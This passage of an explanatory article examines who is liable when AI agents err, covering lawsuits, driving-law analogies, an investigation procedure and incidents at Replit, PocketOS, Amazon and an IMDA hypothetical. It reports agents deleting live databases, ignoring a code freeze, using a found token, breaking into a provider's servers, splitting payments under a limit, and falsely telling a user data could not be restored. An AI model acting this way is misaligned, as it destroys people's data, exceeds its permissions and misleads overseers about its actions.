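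LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers rather than LASST's. It says the incident harmed it by diverting its resources to educating regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023 under the state's unfair competition law, which LASST also invokes.

Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI before the hack, over ChatGPT's harm to consumers. The complaint, by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In late September the attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He cited the Hugging Face attack in support, according to National Law Review's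 *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly tested its technology without adequate safeguards, and says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 known incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That may be a fair objection to being singled out, but it could make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. All three cases are at an early stage.

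### How driving law ties liability to control

Laws on driving go further than most in linking liability to the level of control. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. While such a vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat does not commit an offence if it speeds or jumps a red light. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how it drives. The person still has duties such as keeping the vehicle insured, and must take over if the vehicle gives proper warning and enough time. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

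Under a separate British law from 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. IMDA's group considered a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which one company would pay first and then seek contributions from the others. This would spare people like the haulier a technical dispute, but the group expected that choosing the company would be complicated. The choice is easier with cars because motor insurance is compulsory.

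Drivers using a driver-assistance system must keep watching the road, but the manufacturer can still share liability for a crash. In 2019 a Florida driver using Tesla's Autopilot, one such system, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had overstated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

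In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury ordered it to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Another jury could divide responsibility differently, but the verdict shows that a manufacturer can't count on the driver's duty to supervise as a complete defence.

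No comparable law defines when a clerk stops being responsible for a payment agent. If lawmakers wanted one, they could require providers to state which payments an agent can safely make unattended. The provider would be responsible for errors in those payments, and the clerk only for payments the agent passed on with the invoice attached and enough time to read it.

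## Working out who is responsible after an error

Since no law sets that boundary for a payment agent, the office has to work out who was responsible from the facts of each error. The procedure below is a practical suggestion that also suits assistants and drafts. Someone who did not set up the system, such as the office's outside accountant, should lead it.

1. Stop the harm. Cut off the agent's access to the bank, ask the bank to recall the money, and hold any similar payments.
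2. Preserve the records before anyone changes a setting or installs an update.
3. Rebuild the sequence of events, from the last correct step to the moment somebody noticed the error.
4. List everyone who could have prevented the error, including people who made decisions months earlier.
5. Ask what each of them knew at the time, and what they had the time and authority to do.
6. Decide separately who must explain and fix the problem, whether anyone deserves discipline, and who pays.

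Letting the agent repair its own mistake is unwise. Abdelwahab warns in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that an agent tends to keep going after an error and sometimes makes things worse. A consultant quoted in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* suggests that, if the error has leaked data to a vendor, the company check whether its contract lets it demand that the vendor delete the data and certify the deletion.

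The last step is to decide separately who had a duty, who is to blame and who is liable, because these can be different people. Staff have more reason to give a full account if the office considers discipline only after it knows what happened.

### The records to keep

| Record | What it can establish | How an office loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including standing rules | What people asked for and what they ruled out | Somebody edits a shared prompt and the old wording disappears |
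| Permissions | What the system could reach, and who allowed it | An administrator corrects the setting straight after the error |
| Versions of the model and software | Whether an update changed the system's behaviour | The provider replaces the model |
| Approvals as displayed | What the reviewer could see, and for how long | The log stores only the word "approved" |
| Actions, with times | What the system opened, changed and sent | The log expires, or the agent can delete it |

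The record offices are most likely to lack is one of what the reviewer saw. The log entry "Approved by clerk, 15:41" is the same whether the screen showed both suppliers' names or only a batch number. A stored copy of the screen would show which of these the clerk saw.

The provider holds some of these records, so the office should ask for them in writing on the first day. Claimants outside the company would find them harder to get, and IMDA's working group suggested that the law could help these claimants by requiring companies to keep records.

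The investigators should keep their own drafts too. According to press accounts summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor after outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. A note of who deleted the reference and why would show whether the deletion was a correction or a cover-up.

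### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they act. IMDA warns that a model produces this text in the same way as any other output. The text does not directly trace the process that led to the decision, and it may leave out steps. Researchers disagree about how useful it is. IMDA cites one paper arguing that chain-of-thought is not an explanation and another arguing that it can still be highly informative.

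An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane calls the answer a written confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test system. An investigator should be able to check in the log whether the agent opened the relevant documentation, but cannot check in the same way whether it "guessed". A model asked angrily about a disaster is likely to produce an apology that fits the question, whatever caused the disaster.

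After a similar deletion in 2025, another agent, made by the software company Replit, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reports. It also told its user that he could not restore the data, but he could. That error is a reason to doubt what it wrote about its motives.

Rerunning the task is a better test of what caused an error than the agent's own explanation. Suppose the office gives the payment agent the same invoice 20 times, in a copy of the system with no connection to the bank, and it picks the wrong supplier 17 times. With a supplier number added to the invoice, it makes no mistakes in 20 runs. That is strong evidence that the missing number contributed to the error. A single rerun would prove little, because the agent may behave differently each time. The test works only if the office has kept the original instructions and can still run the same version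 of the agent.

### One wrong payment, three versions

Suppose Norfield Print sends an office a $50,000 invoice for a year's catalogues, and the money goes to Norfield Paints instead. In each version below, the office still owes Norfield Print $50,000 and can ask Norfield Paints for the money back.

In the first version, the assistant proposes the supplier as well as the account code. It wrongly suggests Norfield Paints, the clerk presses Enter, and the bank makes the payment. The investigation starts with the clerk's decision, because the clerk had the invoice open when making it. But if the screen shortened the suggestion to "Norfield P", a careful clerk could have compared it with the invoice and seen nothing wrong.

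In the second version, the weekly report lists $50,000 as overdue to Norfield Paints, and the finance manager pays it without opening the invoice. The manager is now both the user and the person in charge of the process, and could have failed in either role.

In the third version, the agent pays without asking anyone, although the office requires the clerk to authorise payments above $1,750. The investigator therefore has to find out how the payment went through without authorisation.

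| Responsibility moves towards | Assistant's suggestion | Generated report | Agent's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The clerk had plenty of time but accepted the full, wrong name in a second | The manager had the invoice to hand and did not open it | The clerk saw an alert at half past three and ignored it |
| The manager | The clerk had reported the similar names and the manager did nothing | The manager had told staff to stop matching invoices because the report would do it | The manager had raised the limit to $60,000 for a busy week and never lowered it |
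| The deployer | The company let one clerk release any sum alone | The company had cut the manager's checking time to ten minutes | The company had put the limit in the agent's instructions instead of setting it at the bank |
| The provider | The screen cut off the end of the name | The provider had promised that the software checked every payee, and it did not | An update made the agent split the invoice into 29 payments below the limit |

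Several of these facts can be true at once, and dates help sort them out. Suppose the provider released the faulty update on Monday and learned of the splitting from another customer on Tuesday. It warned the office on Wednesday, the manager read the warning on Thursday and did nothing, and the agent paid on Friday. Until Wednesday, only the provider could have acted. By Friday, the manager knew and had the authority to suspend the agent. Much of the blame for this payment is therefore the manager's, although the provider is still responsible for the update.

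The manager then has to explain the decision to the directors and change the procedure. Discipline depends on why the manager did nothing. A manager who forgot deserves more criticism than one whom a director had told to keep the payments moving. Compensation is decided separately. If Norfield Paints has gone bankrupt and the provider's contract caps its liability at $6,000, the company will lose at least $44,000, whoever is to blame.

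A finding that "the company" was responsible is incomplete until it names whoever made the decision. The chain can also include more than four parties. In the one March outage that involved an AI tool, Amazon says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The people who could have prevented the outage therefore include whoever should have updated the wiki. They also include the designers of the systems, because Amazon accepts that those systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have.

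### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's agent. Lemkin and Replit agree that the agent deleted data from his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never be possible.

The rest comes mainly from Lemkin, who posted screenshots of his exchanges with the agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. According to SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin later wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that restoring the data had worked after all. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that could be restored.

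Lemkin could tell the agent what not to do, but Replit decided whether an agent doing development work could reach live data. After the incident, Replit began separating development work from live data automatically, which shows it could have prevented the deletion. Whether it was careless depends on what it already knew about the danger, and NDTV reported that Masad promised a review of what had happened. On the known facts, most of the responsibility is Replit's. Some would shift to Lemkin if he knew the agent could reach the live data and had an easy way to prevent it.

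### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. According to Crane, the agent ran into a problem with login details and found a token, a digital key, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. This took a single command to Railway's API, the channel programs use to send it instructions.

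Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and deleted the volume. He also confirms that deletions through the API took effect immediately, although Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. This second point is good evidence because it counts against his own company.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS received more access than it needed without a clear warning. A Railway spokesperson emphasized the customer's role, telling TechRepublic that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

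They also differ on backups. Crane wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old, but Railway later restored everything from copies that had only appeared to be gone. His post is therefore good evidence of what he knew that weekend, but not of how much data was lost in the end.

| Party | What it could have done | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token away from the agent, and kept a recent backup with another company | Crane says he did not know what the token could do, but quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
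| Railway | Delayed deletions through the API | It already delayed them on its dashboard |
| Cursor | Blocked the command or required approval | Crane says it advertised such protection and that the protection had failed before |
| Anthropic | Trained the model to ask first | Crane left the model's part for a later article |

Railway is the most responsible for the immediate deletion, because it knew enough about the danger to build a delay for people who used the dashboard. PocketOS is responsible for relying on one company for both its data and its backups. The case against Cursor is based on Crane's account, and a log of what Cursor's safeguards did would strengthen or weaken that case.

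The delay in recovery needs its own investigation. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether he would get the data back. Railway's spokesperson told TechRepublic that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody else was already handling the case. Meanwhile, rental firms had customers at the counter on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings. Those firms had no part in choosing the agent, the token or the host, and restoring the data did not undo the disruption to their business that day.

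### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

On 20 February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon accepts that a disruption in December affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region in mainland China. According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, it also accepts that an AI tool was involved, which a spokesperson called a coincidence, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

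According to the newspaper's four unnamed sources, as summarised by GeekWire, the interruption lasted 13 hours, and engineers had let Kiro make changes when it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon describes the event as brief and attributes it to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not to AI. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion is therefore an unconfirmed claim by anonymous sources.

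The two sides also disagree about a second outage, at least partly over which Amazon division had the problem. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

If the newspaper's sources are right, user error and a bad choice by the agent both contributed to the December outage. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Excessive permissions can indeed be a problem in any of these cases, but the agent still made a difference if an engineer with the same permissions would not have deleted the environment. The instructions to Kiro and the log of its actions would help investigators judge whether that is so.

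The term "user error" also doesn't specify which user was at fault. The engineer may have been careless, or somebody else may have set up the permissions wrongly. Jacobs quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If they were foreseeable, the managers who let an agent change live systems without a second person's review share the blame. Amazon has since made such reviews mandatory.

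Amazon was the provider, the deployer and the user's employer, so its customers could hold it responsible whichever label is correct. The label matters more to the engineer, who could face discipline, and to Amazon's sales of such tools to other companies. That commercial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's own account. The unnamed employees may also have had their own reasons to talk, since some were already sceptical of the company's push to use AI.

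### The assistant that broke into a cloud provider

In IMDA's hypothetical case, Alice's personal assistant agent has to book a class at midnight and breaks into the servers of a cloud provider, Z, to get her details. Company Y built the assistant with another company's model and a third company's browser tool. Z suffers more downtime, and some of the people whose documents leaked become victims of identity theft. The case describes Alice's precautions and Z's security. For the other parties, the table lists measures that the working group thought reasonable. It also gives an example, for each party, of a fact that would put it at fault.

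| Party | Reasonable care | A fact that would put it at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to follow instructions, tested it and disclosed its weaknesses | It knew the model often skipped requests for approval and told nobody |
| Tool provider | Supplied a browser tool that worked correctly | The agent used a website known to be harmful, which the tool could have blocked |
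| Company Y | Tested the agent, provided approval features and warned users | Its tests had shown the agent breaking the law and it released the agent anyway |
| Alice | Told the agent, with every new task, to ask before high-impact actions | She had told it to get the place at any cost |
| Z | Took industry-standard security measures | It had left a known weakness unrepaired |

All five could have taken this care and the break-in could still have happened, because each safeguard fails occasionally. Suppose the model fails to follow the instruction to ask in one difficult task out of 100, Y's safeguards miss one such lapse in 100, and Z's defences fail against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, one difficult task in a million ends in a break-in, so an assistant that handles ten million difficult tasks a year causes about ten break-ins. The real number could be higher, since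 an agent that can get round one safeguard may be good at getting round others.

Under negligence, Z and the people whose data leaked would then probably recover nothing. Even if Y owed them a duty of care, they could not show that Y had breached it. If they claimed that Alice should have worded her instruction more firmly, they would have difficulty proving causation. The agent described the action as high-impact in its chain-of-thought but went ahead anyway, which suggests that it would have ignored a firmer instruction too. But the chain-of-thought is uncertain evidence, so a court might want to see reruns with different wording. A defendant could also argue that nobody would foresee this kind of harm from an assistant that makes restaurant bookings.

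Suppose Z loses $80,000 and the victims of identity theft lose $20,000. For strict liability, IMDA's group considered making the model developer, the system provider and any deployer liable together, so that a victim could claim the whole loss from any of them. Most of the group treated Alice as a user rather than a deployer, so she would pay nothing.

| Rule | Developer and Y pay | Victims bear |
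|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if everyone took care | $0 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability with a $70,000 cap | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability to the agent's direct victim only | $80,000 | $20,000 |

The last row illustrates the group's idea of limiting liability by "hops". The agent harmed Z directly, while the identity thieves harmed the others only after Z's documents became public. This limit would make the cost easier to predict, but it would exclude people who had even less chance than Z to protect themselves.

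If the law required Y to pay first, Y would still have to show why the agent acted as it did before it could claim a share from the developer. If a court assigned the developer 60% of the $100,000 because the developer had the most control over the model's behaviour, Y would get $60,000 back, possibly after years of argument over the logs.
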